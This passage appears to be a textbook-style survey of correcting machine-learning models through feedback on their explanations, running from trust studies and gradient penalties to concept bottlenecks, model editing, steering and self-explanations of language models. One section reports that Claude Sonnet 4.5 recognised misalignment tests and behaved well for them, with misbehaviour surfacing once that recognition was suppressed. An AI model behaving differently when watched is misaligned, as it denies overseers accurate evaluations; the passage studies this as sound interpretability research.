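Being able to correct a system does not always make people trust it more. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that both types of feedback raised trust in their weak classifier, while explanations lowered it. With the strong classifier, people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who had neither feedback nor explanations. They may not have understood why a classifier that was usually right needed their help.

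Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found a more general negative effect. They showed 153 people a simulated system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some people only reported whether the system was right, while others also corrected it by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same during the session. The researchers think this is because correcting a mistake takes time and makes the mistake more memorable.

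A box around a face is part of the system's answer and does not explain it. This experiment is therefore about correcting outputs, as Alice does when she moves a message to another folder, and its results may not apply to correcting explanations.

The same researchers tested both kinds of correction in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). For the first experiment, they combined data from two groups in the face study with data from two new groups, totaling 107 people. Some people in the new groups drew boxes but believed that their corrections would not affect the system, while others only judged its answers but believed that it was learning from them. Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect.

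The effect of making corrections was also weaker than before. People who corrected the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, but their trust and their estimates of its accuracy didn't differ significantly from those of people who only judged its answers. Honeycutt and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that feedback lowered both. That claim rests mainly on the 2020 experiment, and the new experiment isn't an independent check because it reuses some of the same data.

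The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, involved correcting explanations. A naive Bayes classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that contributed most. To give it obvious faults, the researchers had reversed the values of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as evidence of history. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the predictions and rated the word lists, and some also changed the lists. The groups didn't differ significantly in trust or in how accurate they thought the classifier was.

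Honeycutt and colleagues think the task made the difference. Correcting the system draws attention to its failures when the answer is a matter of fact, such as whether a photograph contains a face. But it is partly a matter of opinion which words best identify a topic, so people who edit the list may feel that they are teaching the system to think as they do. This is plausible, but as the researchers acknowledge, only the text experiments provided explanations. The expanded face experiment found no significant effect on trust either, so the difference may be smaller than they suggest.

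They also review research in which control had positive effects. In one study, people who could adjust the weights of a system that recommended academic papers rated the same recommendations as more relevant. In another, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. Research on human teams suggests that how feedback is handled also matters, since people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their views and less if the leader ignored them.

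Smith-Renner and colleagues' classifiers didn't change during the session, and neither did those in the 2026 experiments. This let the researchers separate the effect of giving feedback from that of using a better system, but participants never saw their corrections work. EluciDebug responded to every correction, though Kulesza and colleagues reported no measure of trust. It therefore remains unclear how much people trust a system after they have successfully corrected its explanation.

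People can also believe that a system has improved when it hasn't. In both textbook experiments, the classifier was right 80% of the time throughout, but people in every group, including those who had given no feedback, thought it became more accurate. Among people who gave no feedback to Smith-Renner and colleagues' weak classifier, 53% expected it to correct one of its earlier mistakes by itself. After deleting "bob", Alice shouldn't rely on her impression that the program now sorts mail better. She can check whether EluciDebug marks Bob's message about the pitcher as having changed folders, and then watch where his next few messages about baseball go.

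## Correcting neural networks with feedback on their explanations

In EluciDebug, the bars that Alice drags represent numbers the classifier uses, so editing the explanation also edits the classifier. A neural network's explanation, by contrast, is usually a list of word scores or a heatmap, which a separate procedure calculates from thousands or millions of weights. If Alice crosses "bob" off such a list, the network stays the same until another procedure uses her edit to update the weights.

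### Why edits need translating

The small network that illustrated layer-wise relevance propagation shows the difficulty. The explanation gave "bob" 4 points, 3 through one hidden neuron and 1 through another, and Carol wants "bob" to have zero. If she deletes the first neuron, "goalie" also loses a point, and "bob" still has 1 point from the second.

Here she could delete "bob" from the network's inputs. That would be too crude if the word sometimes matters, for instance because a well-known goalie is also called Bob. Deleting an input also doesn't work for faults that involve many inputs. For example, in a network that classifies photographs, no single input represents snow in the background.

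Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of dying. It learned that asthma lowers the risk, probably because patients with asthma had received prompt and aggressive treatment. Since this was a generalized additive model, a doctor could fix it by setting the asthma term to zero. A neural network could learn the same thing from the same records but would have no asthma term to edit. Weld and Bansal expect that there are ways to carry edits from an explanation back to the original model, at least for particular types of model. Researchers have since tried changing the training objective, the training data, and the network's architecture.

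### Penalising the use of irrelevant inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the user's correction into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Their explanations are input gradients, which measure how quickly the prediction changes as each input changes slightly. The user supplies a mask, A, with a 1 for every input that shouldn't matter in a particular example and a 0 for the rest. Training then minimises

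L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The term with y rewards right answers. For example n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct category and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to category k. The term is large when the network gives the correct category a low probability.
- The term with A rewards right reasons. It takes the gradient of the log probabilities for each input xₙⱼ that the user has marked, and squares it. Unmarked inputs add nothing.
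- The term with θ is a common addition that keeps the network's weights small.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

The loss also works for simpler models, such as the toy mail classifier. Bob's message about the pitcher has a total of 1.5, which the standard logistic function converts to a probability of 0.82 for hockey. The correct folder is baseball, so the right-answers term is −log 0.18, or about 1.7. With two categories, the gradient for an input with weight w is w(1 − 2p), where p is the probability of hockey. For "bob" this is about −1.9, or 3.6 when squared. Reducing the weight of "bob" to zero removes that penalty and also lowers the right-answers term to 0.2. On Bob's messages about hockey, the same change would remove the penalty but raise the right-answers term, because his name helps the classifier get those right.

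The balance between the terms therefore matters. Carol can't find the right balance by trying several values of λ₁ and keeping the most accurate model, because her test messages probably contain the same false clue as her training messages. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is much too high, the network does no better than random guessing.

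They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, each with a small grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% for the same type of network trained on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant in every training image, test accuracy returned to the level for digits without squares.

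A person may not need to mark every image, which would take a long time. In a simpler task with coloured pixels, marking about 5% of the images made the network switch from one rule to another. Fifty marked images, or 0.2%, were enough if every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also offer a version for people who don't know which inputs are irrelevant. It trains a network, marks the inputs that mattered most to it, and trains another network that has to rely on different inputs. An expert can then compare the networks and choose the one whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits, the second network avoided the squares, though some later ones used them again.

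The main danger with this kind of correction is that the gradient can be small while the fault remains, since it only measures the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the input for Bob's name is always 0 or 1, and a network's hockey score rises by 3 points as that input goes from 0.25 to 0.75 but stays flat on either side. The gradient is then zero at both 0 and 1, so the explanation gives Bob's name no importance and the penalty disappears. Yet adding his name to a message still adds 3 points. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the point where a prediction changes. The recovery in test accuracy shows that their network had stopped relying on the squares, but the gradients alone couldn't have confirmed this.

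Masks can also be hard to specify. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, give the example of a heatmap that highlights a red sports car. The network might be relying on the colour, the type of car, or the presence of any car. A user who objects only to the colour can't express this by marking pixels. Later researchers have replaced the gradient with other attributions, or rewarded networks for using relevant inputs instead of penalising them for using irrelevant ones. Teso and colleagues report a comparison of these methods in which none did best on every test.

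### Turning corrections into training examples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, leave the loss alone and change the training data. They call their approach explanatory interactive learning, and their method, CAIPI, works with any classifier:

1. The program selects an unlabelled example, usually one that it is unsure about.
2. It shows the user its prediction and a LIME explanation.
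3. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects it. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that shouldn't have counted.
4. The program makes copies of the example with the same label but with random or alternative values for the marked parts.
5. It adds the copies to the training data and retrains.

Suppose Bob writes a message about a goalie. The program correctly labels it hockey, but its explanation lists "bob" as the main reason. Alice marks the name, and the program creates copies of the message with the name changed to Carol, Dave and others, all labelled hockey.

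Teso and Kersting explain why this works for a linear classifier that tries to keep every example at least a certain distance, the margin, from the boundary between categories. Two copies that lie exactly on the margin have the same score. Since they differ only in their senders, the classifier must give both senders the same weight, so it can no longer use the sender to tell the messages apart.

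However, when CAIPI's prediction is wrong, the user corrects only the label, not the explanation. Alice would just relabel Bob's message about the pitcher, although it is the message that made her notice the fault. The copies of his hockey messages may not fix the fault either, because none of them is a baseball message with his name on it. If his name had appeared only in hockey messages, it would still perfectly predict hockey after the program added the copies. Alice would also need to supply some of his baseball messages, and could start with the relabelled one about the pitcher.

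Teso and Kersting added misleading squares like those in the digits to pictures of clothing. A network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above the 85% reached with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

These figures show the effect of perfect feedback, because the researchers simulated a user who correctly marked the square in every training image. Their 17 human participants only watched a model learn and judged whether to believe in it. For real users, whose corrections may sometimes be wrong, Teso and Kersting suggest giving the altered copies less weight.

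Some models also barely respond to this feedback. On the coloured-pixel task, where two different rules give the same answers on all the data, Teso and Kersting tried to push classifiers towards one rule. A classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features hardly changed, because it could fit the extra examples and still use both rules. A similar classifier that tends to use few features moved clearly towards the intended rule.

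### Correcting named concepts inside a network

People can also act on the network's internal features. Teso and colleagues describe FIND, a tool that shows a word cloud for each feature a text classifier has learned and lets people switch features off. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, FIND works better on conspicuous faults, such as gender bias in an abusive language detector, than on subtle ones. A feature could also combine "bob" with "goalie" and "puck", and Alice would then lose all three by switching it off.

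Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid that problem by building networks whose internal features have names from the start. One part of the network, g, predicts concepts from the input, and another part, f, makes the final prediction from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the prediction is the severity of arthritis. The developers need training images that experts have labelled with these concepts. After training, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change that concept's value, and f recalculates the severity.

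Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Even without corrections, the concept networks were about as accurate as an ordinary network on this task. They were slightly worse at identifying bird species, with error rates of 20% to 24% compared with 17.5%. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels, so the experiment didn't test whether radiologists would notice the mistakes.

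This type of correction changes one prediction but not the network's weights. If the same flaw appears in the next patient's x-ray, the network may detect a bone spur again. The radiologist's correction is like Alice dragging a single message to another folder in a program that doesn't learn from it. In the bird network, where f is a single layer of weights, a developer could make a lasting change by setting a concept's weight to zero. But that only helps if the network shouldn't use the concept, not if it doesn't recognise it reliably.

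Corrections can also make a network less accurate. Koh and colleagues trained one network with little emphasis on predicting the concepts accurately, and replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased its errors. Its internal features were named after the concepts but didn't quite represent them.

A more serious problem for Carol is that an explanation based on concepts can conceal a fault in how the network detects them. Suppose her network has the concept "describes a hockey match" and has learned to detect it partly from Bob's name. The explanation "hockey, because the message describes a hockey match" would look sensible. Koh and colleagues point out that such a network can still score well on concept accuracy if the test data contain the same false clue. A related problem is leakage, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes to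 passing on concepts as scores or probabilities. Small differences in a score, such as 0.90 rather than 0.93, could carry information about the sender to f, although none of the concepts concerns the sender.

Concepts can nevertheless protect a network from some false clues without anyone correcting it. Koh and colleagues put each bird species on its own type of background in training and switched the backgrounds in testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the test images wrong, while the concept networks got 48% to 50% wrong. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the concept networks were less likely to associate the two.

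Recent work has made these networks easier to build. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes ways to convert an already trained network, including a method that needs concept labels for only a small set of examples. It is less clear how to choose what to correct, and *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes the lack of a principled approach to interventions.

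### Testing a correction

To test whether people can correct a model, researchers usually plant a fault in it, so that they know what people should find. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes several such tests. The table adds a check for whether the correction causes harm elsewhere, which any correction needs.

| Test | Procedure | What it can miss |
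|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Show people a faulty model's predictions, with or without explanations, and ask what it relies on | Whether they can fix it |
| Choose the sounder model | Show people two models with similar accuracy, one of them faulty, and ask which they prefer | Whether they know what is wrong with the other |
| Improve the model | Apply people's corrections, then measure accuracy on data where the false clue is absent or random | Whether a gain came from removing the fault or from something else |
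| Check for harm | Compare accuracy before and after on cases that the fault didn't affect | Damage to types of case that the test data don't include |

Researchers first have to confirm that the model has learned the planted clue. Idahl and colleagues measure how common a clue is and how well it predicts one category:

coverage = examples with the clue ÷ all examples
productivity = examples with the clue in its most common category ÷ examples with the clue

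The word "Posting" in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup messages had a coverage of 0.22 and a productivity of 0.99, so their classifier unsurprisingly used it. A planted clue should also look natural. Some researchers had inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, which produced odd sentences that a reader might notice without any explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead removed every negative review containing "movie" from the training data. The resulting model was 47.5% accurate on test reviews with that word, about the same as guessing, though the clue affected fewer than 3.3% of the examples.

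Because this clue is so rare, the choice of examples people see matters a great deal. Someone who read ten random explanations would have at most a 29% chance of seeing one that involved "movie". Idahl and colleagues complain that many experiments show people only examples with the fault, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

A more direct way to check a repair is to add the clue and see whether the model's prediction changes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) take cases that lack the clue and that the model doesn't assign to the category associated with it. Their spurious score is the proportion of these cases that switch to that category when the clue is added. They count a model as faulty if it scores above 0.85 and as normal if it scores below 0.1.

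In the toy mail classifier, five of the eight word combinations without "bob" go to baseball. Adding "bob" moves all five to hockey, so the score is 1. If Carol lowers the weight of "bob" from 3 to 1.5, Bob's message about the pitcher goes to the right folder, but his name still moves three of the five combinations to hockey: the one with none of the other words, the one with only "inning", and the one with "goalie", "pitcher" and "inning". The score is then 0.6, so she has corrected the message she noticed but left much of the fault in place. Lowering the weight to zero brings the score to zero.

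### Do explanations reveal faults that nobody suspects?

All these corrections depend on someone noticing the fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. With the animals removed, the network could still tell the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time, and heatmaps correctly emphasised the background.

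The researchers then asked 54 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With three types of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the faulty model anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. A model that relies on a false clue, such as the background, is harder to catch because its predictions are often right.

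The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only some participants about possible false clues. The table shows the median ratings on the same scale.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
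| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked when people weren't warned, and that only concept activation vectors worked when they were. This is fair if success means rejecting the faulty model, but heatmaps and concept activation vectors did make unwarned people less willing to recommend it, without changing their median willingness to recommend the sound model. Such doubts might prompt Carol to investigate, though she wouldn't know from them what to correct.

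Heatmaps also often highlighted the hospital tag on an x-ray even when the network didn't use it. A developer who trusted the heatmaps could waste time correcting a fault that didn't exist.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the automated measures that accompanied the user study. They found that heatmaps of pure noise scored almost as well as ideal ones on these measures. They instead train a classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones by their explanations. The classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time on networks it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Influential training examples were usually the most informative type of explanation.

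The explanations therefore contained evidence of the fault, but often in a form that people couldn't see. This is consistent with the user study. The classifier had an advantage over any developer because it learned from 70 faulty and 70 sound networks for each planted clue, whereas Carol has one network and no examples of the fault she is looking for.

### What researchers have tried so far

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey suggests that naive Bayes is easier to correct than other models. Only four of the 15 studies it covers used feedback to adjust a model's parameters directly, and all four used naive Bayes. The others changed the training data or the training process. Four studies used simulated users, and five used the same collection of newsgroup messages, so the evidence covers a narrow range of faults and people.

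Most of the studies explained one prediction at a time, so rare faults take a lot of work to find. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest explaining groups of predictions instead, such as all the mistakes of one kind. They knew of nobody who had tried this in this setting. Carol could ask which words mattered most across all the baseball messages wrongly put in the hockey folder, and Bob's name would probably be near the top.

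Teso and colleagues also describe a method that leaves the network unchanged. Users edit rules that approximate its behaviour, and the program applies the edited rules on top of the network's predictions. This works as a quick patch without retraining, but the results get worse when the users' rules differ too much from what the network has learned.

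## Understanding and correcting large language models

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots are language models with further training to follow instructions. Suppose a chatbot that sorts Alice's mail has wrongly learned that Marsh, a baseball player, plays hockey. It puts every message about him in the hockey folder.

Alice can ask the model for its reasons and get an answer in plain English. Carol can add a sentence about Marsh to the model's instructions, train the model further, or look for the fact among billions of weights and change it there. The explanation is now easy to read, but the model is far harder to inspect than a list of word weights.

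### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms and concepts", as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) puts it. A language model splits text into words or parts of words and represents each as a list of numbers called an activation. Dozens of layers then update these activations in turn. In each layer, attention heads move information between words, and a component called an MLP processes each word separately. Researchers often treat MLPs as a memory, in which the activation for a name such as "Marsh" acts as a key and the MLP returns a value that adds information about the person, such as his sport.

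Causal tracing is a way to find where the model holds such a fact:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the name, so that it no longer gives the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activation at one place, and see how far the right answer recovers.

tracing effect = p(right answer, with noise and one activation restored) − p(right answer, with noise)

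In this example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect at that activation would be 0.499.

Model editing then changes the fact. A well-known method, ROME, alters the weights W of one MLP so that the key k for a name returns a new value v*:

W′k = v*

It finds v* by adjusting the value step by step until the model gives the answer the editor wants. A later method, MEMIT, spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

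### Does finding a fact help to change it?

ROME's designers used average tracing results to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing works as a guide for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers, and measured success as

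rewrite score = (p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875.

The size of the tracing effect did little to predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

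Those two percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers' other experiments are more convincing. They tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

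Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a name builds up over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, Carol could learn exactly where the model stores Marsh's sport and still do better by always editing layer 6. They caution that they tested only short factual prompts and fairly small models.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the editor has found where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), researchers tried to change a model's truthfulness by intervening on single attention heads. Of 24 heads they picked at random, five worked as well as the heads that earlier analysis had singled out.

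### A kind of understanding that did help

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the doubts about causal tracing. Training only the parts of a model that causal tracing identified often worked no better than training the whole model, but using a different analysis to choose the parts did help.

Guo and colleagues distinguish the parts of a network that look up a fact from the parts that turn it into an answer. For Marsh, some MLPs would add "hockey" to the activation for his name, and later components would use this to produce the word. They argue that causal tracing favours the later components because it measures effects on the output. Editing those components may change the answer to one question but leave "hockey" in place for the model to retrieve when answering others.

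To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Then they retrained only the MLPs in those layers to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a different sport, and compared the result with edits guided by causal tracing. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

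The edits to the lookup stage carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, a format that the editing hadn't used, and were harder to undo. After retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the original facts about the other half, while models edited at the lookup stage recovered only about 20%.

This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can improve a repair, but the relearning result comes from one task. In the other tasks, the original facts were too easy or too hard to recover no matter which parts the researchers had edited. Finding the lookup stage also took manual analysis, and the probes worked because there were only three sports to tell apart.

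Many editors still don't work this way. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that mainstream methods edit MLPs in early layers, and several recent papers describe how such edits fail:

- According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), unrelated behaviour drifts as MEMIT's edits accumulate, because nothing in the method explicitly protects what the model already has right.
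- *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that edited facts can fail to generalise or revert to the old answer.
- *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that an edit can work on the edited prompt but do worse on natural questions and free-form answers.

The last problem would matter most to Carol. She might edit the model until it completes "Marsh plays the sport of" with "baseball", then find that his messages still go to the hockey folder, so she needs to test the edit on mail.

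### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Some faults involve a concept rather than a single fact. Carol might want the model to give less weight to a sender's status, or to stop treating every "match" as a reference to hockey. She would need to find the concept inside the network, which is difficult because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that turns an activation x into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list as x̂. Training minimises

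‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second counts the features in use. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as baseball. People or language models then label the features based on the texts that activate them.

Steering uses such a concept to change the model's behaviour as it runs. The simplest version adds a direction w, which represents the concept, to the activation h:

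h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the concept. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from labelled examples. The difference-in-means method, for instance, subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods on 500 concepts and two models. In the detection test, each method had to tell whether a text contained a concept. In the steering test, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

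3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. A model that outputs "baseball" in reply to everything would therefore score zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, several methods | Not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
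| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting (here, putting a written instruction before the request) was the best way to steer the model, followed by fine-tuning (training it further on examples).

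The table also shows that a method can detect a concept well but control it poorly. The linear probe was nearly the best detector and almost useless for steering. Using labelled examples to choose a better autoencoder feature greatly improved detection but not steering. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed to do both, was the only method based on the model's internals that came close to fine-tuning.

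The benchmark is a limited guide to correction because it tests how well methods add a topic, whereas Carol wants to remove a fault. Prompting also has an obvious advantage with models trained to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders' poor scores are partly due to poor labels.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on the last point. They labelled features by matching them to the tags people had put on forum posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the autoencoders then steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. They still steered less well than prompting. The comparison with LoRA also somewhat favours the autoencoders, because LoRA was tested on the original benchmark's concepts and the autoencoders on up to 50 selected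 matches per forum. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier.

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products. They think its value lies in research, where it can help check a feature's label. If turning a feature up makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is probably right.

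### Repairs that used a model's internals

The best-known success involved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested the model for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. The measured rate was 0%, but only because the model often recognised the tests and behaved well for them. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

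The researchers had repaired a test without making the model safer, since its weights stayed the same. The repair still mattered because developers can't correct misbehaviour that their tests don't reveal. The researchers needed only a partial understanding of the model. Their best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders but later made them a lower priority. The team still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends that researchers who already know what they want to study collect examples of it instead.

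In other successes, researchers changed what a model learned or wrote. Orgad and colleagues describe a robotics project that estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed performance. After discarding the harmful ones, the researchers matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the data. Wu and colleagues mention a study that used sparse autoencoders to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a type of search pattern, in its code. No other method in that study gave better control without doing more harm to the model's other abilities.

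### Explanations that models write about themselves

Alice is unlikely to use any of these tools, but she can ask the model why a message about Marsh went to the hockey folder. It might reply that the message discusses a match and a team. The model produces this plausible explanation the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to describe how it chose the folder.

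Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more plausibly an explanation, because the model processes it as input and it can affect the answer. But it may still leave out what mattered most. For example, it could list three features of the message but leave out that the model associates Marsh with the wrong sport.

Recent measurements justify some suspicion of models' explanations of themselves. In Hong and Roth's experiment and in *Would this change your answer?*, ordinary explanations did little or nothing to help readers predict the models' behaviour. That doesn't prove the explanations false, but the second study also found wrong details in the more specific ones that models gave after training.

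Orgad and colleagues cite findings that signals of truthfulness in a model's activations sometimes contradict what it writes. In one project, researchers used those signals to choose which of a model's own answers to train it on, and the model then made fewer false statements.

Orgad and colleagues therefore treat understandability and faithfulness as independent. They note that researchers often judge explanations for non-experts by whether they seem coherent and reasonable. The model's answer about the match and the team would do well on such a test.

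A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. Google DeepMind's team lists it among the simple methods to try first, but warns that a lie detector could pass a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions and still miss real deception. The reasoning is best treated as a hypothesis, which can be tested by making a small change to the input. Carol could replace Marsh's name with another baseball player's and leave the rest of the message alone. If the message then moves to the baseball folder, the name made the difference, whatever reasoning the model wrote.

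### Telling a chatbot that it is wrong

Once Alice knows the cause, she can type "Marsh plays baseball." The model will probably reply with an apology and sort the remaining messages properly, because her sentence is now part of the text it processes. A new conversation won't include that sentence, and the model's weights will be the same as before. Alice therefore hasn't corrected the model, if correction means changing it so that a fault goes away.

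Carol's sentence applies to every later message in the conversation, so she has done more than drag one message to another folder. She can also add it to the instructions that precede every conversation, which fixes the fault for everyone who uses the mail program. This leaves the model unchanged, so it seems fair to say that she has corrected the program and not the model. AxBench suggests that this is often a sensible choice, especially as prompting scored higher on the larger of its two models. It may also be her only choice, because most interpretability methods need a model's weights or activations, and companies often keep those of their strongest models private.

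An instruction corrects only the program that includes it, so another program built on the same model will still get Marsh wrong. A list of exceptions can also grow until it is hard to manage. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* mentions a similar problem with methods that store new facts outside the model. These methods make corrections easy to trace but become harder to run as corrections accumulate.

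Changes to the weights may not be permanent either. Guo and colleagues cite research in which examples in a prompt brought back knowledge that developers had tried to suppress. Because neither an apology nor an edit proves that the model has been corrected, Carol should start a new conversation, ask about Marsh in several different ways and send some test messages through the program.

### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

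Prompting can fix many faults without anyone looking inside the model, which raises the question of what interpretability research is for. Orgad and colleagues argue that the field should judge its work partly by the actions it makes possible. They call a study actionable if its insights about a model lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability.

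They rate studies on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely a study specifies an action, from "This could inform safety research" at the low end to full instructions for carrying out an edit at the high end. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. A study can have one without the other, for example if it describes a way to improve training in detail but never tries it.

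They offer researchers a checklist:

1. Define the specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who will use the results, such as developers or policymakers.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Where possible, carry out the action and measure its effects.
5. Use realistic settings, including large models and data that isn't artificial.
6. Check that the method beats standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives its audience useful explanations.

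The comparison with standard alternatives is probably the most valuable item. Researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, which AxBench shows can be misleading. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly complain that explanations rarely influence real work.

Actionability is broader than correctability, though. If a model's activations show that it is unsure about a message, the program could pass the message to Alice. That insight would be actionable, but the model would keep making the same mistakes.

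A more serious difficulty is that an action can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong or irrelevant. Orgad and colleagues say that real applications provide evidence that an insight reflects how the model works, and they count ROME among the concrete and well-validated successes. Yet Hase and colleagues found that ROME works at layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact, and the experiment with attention heads produced equally good edits at randomly chosen places. Orgad and colleagues partly address this elsewhere by recommending a check of whether a component explains a behaviour better than the alternatives do. Any claim that a repair has confirmed an explanation needs that check.

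### Understanding as a scientific aim

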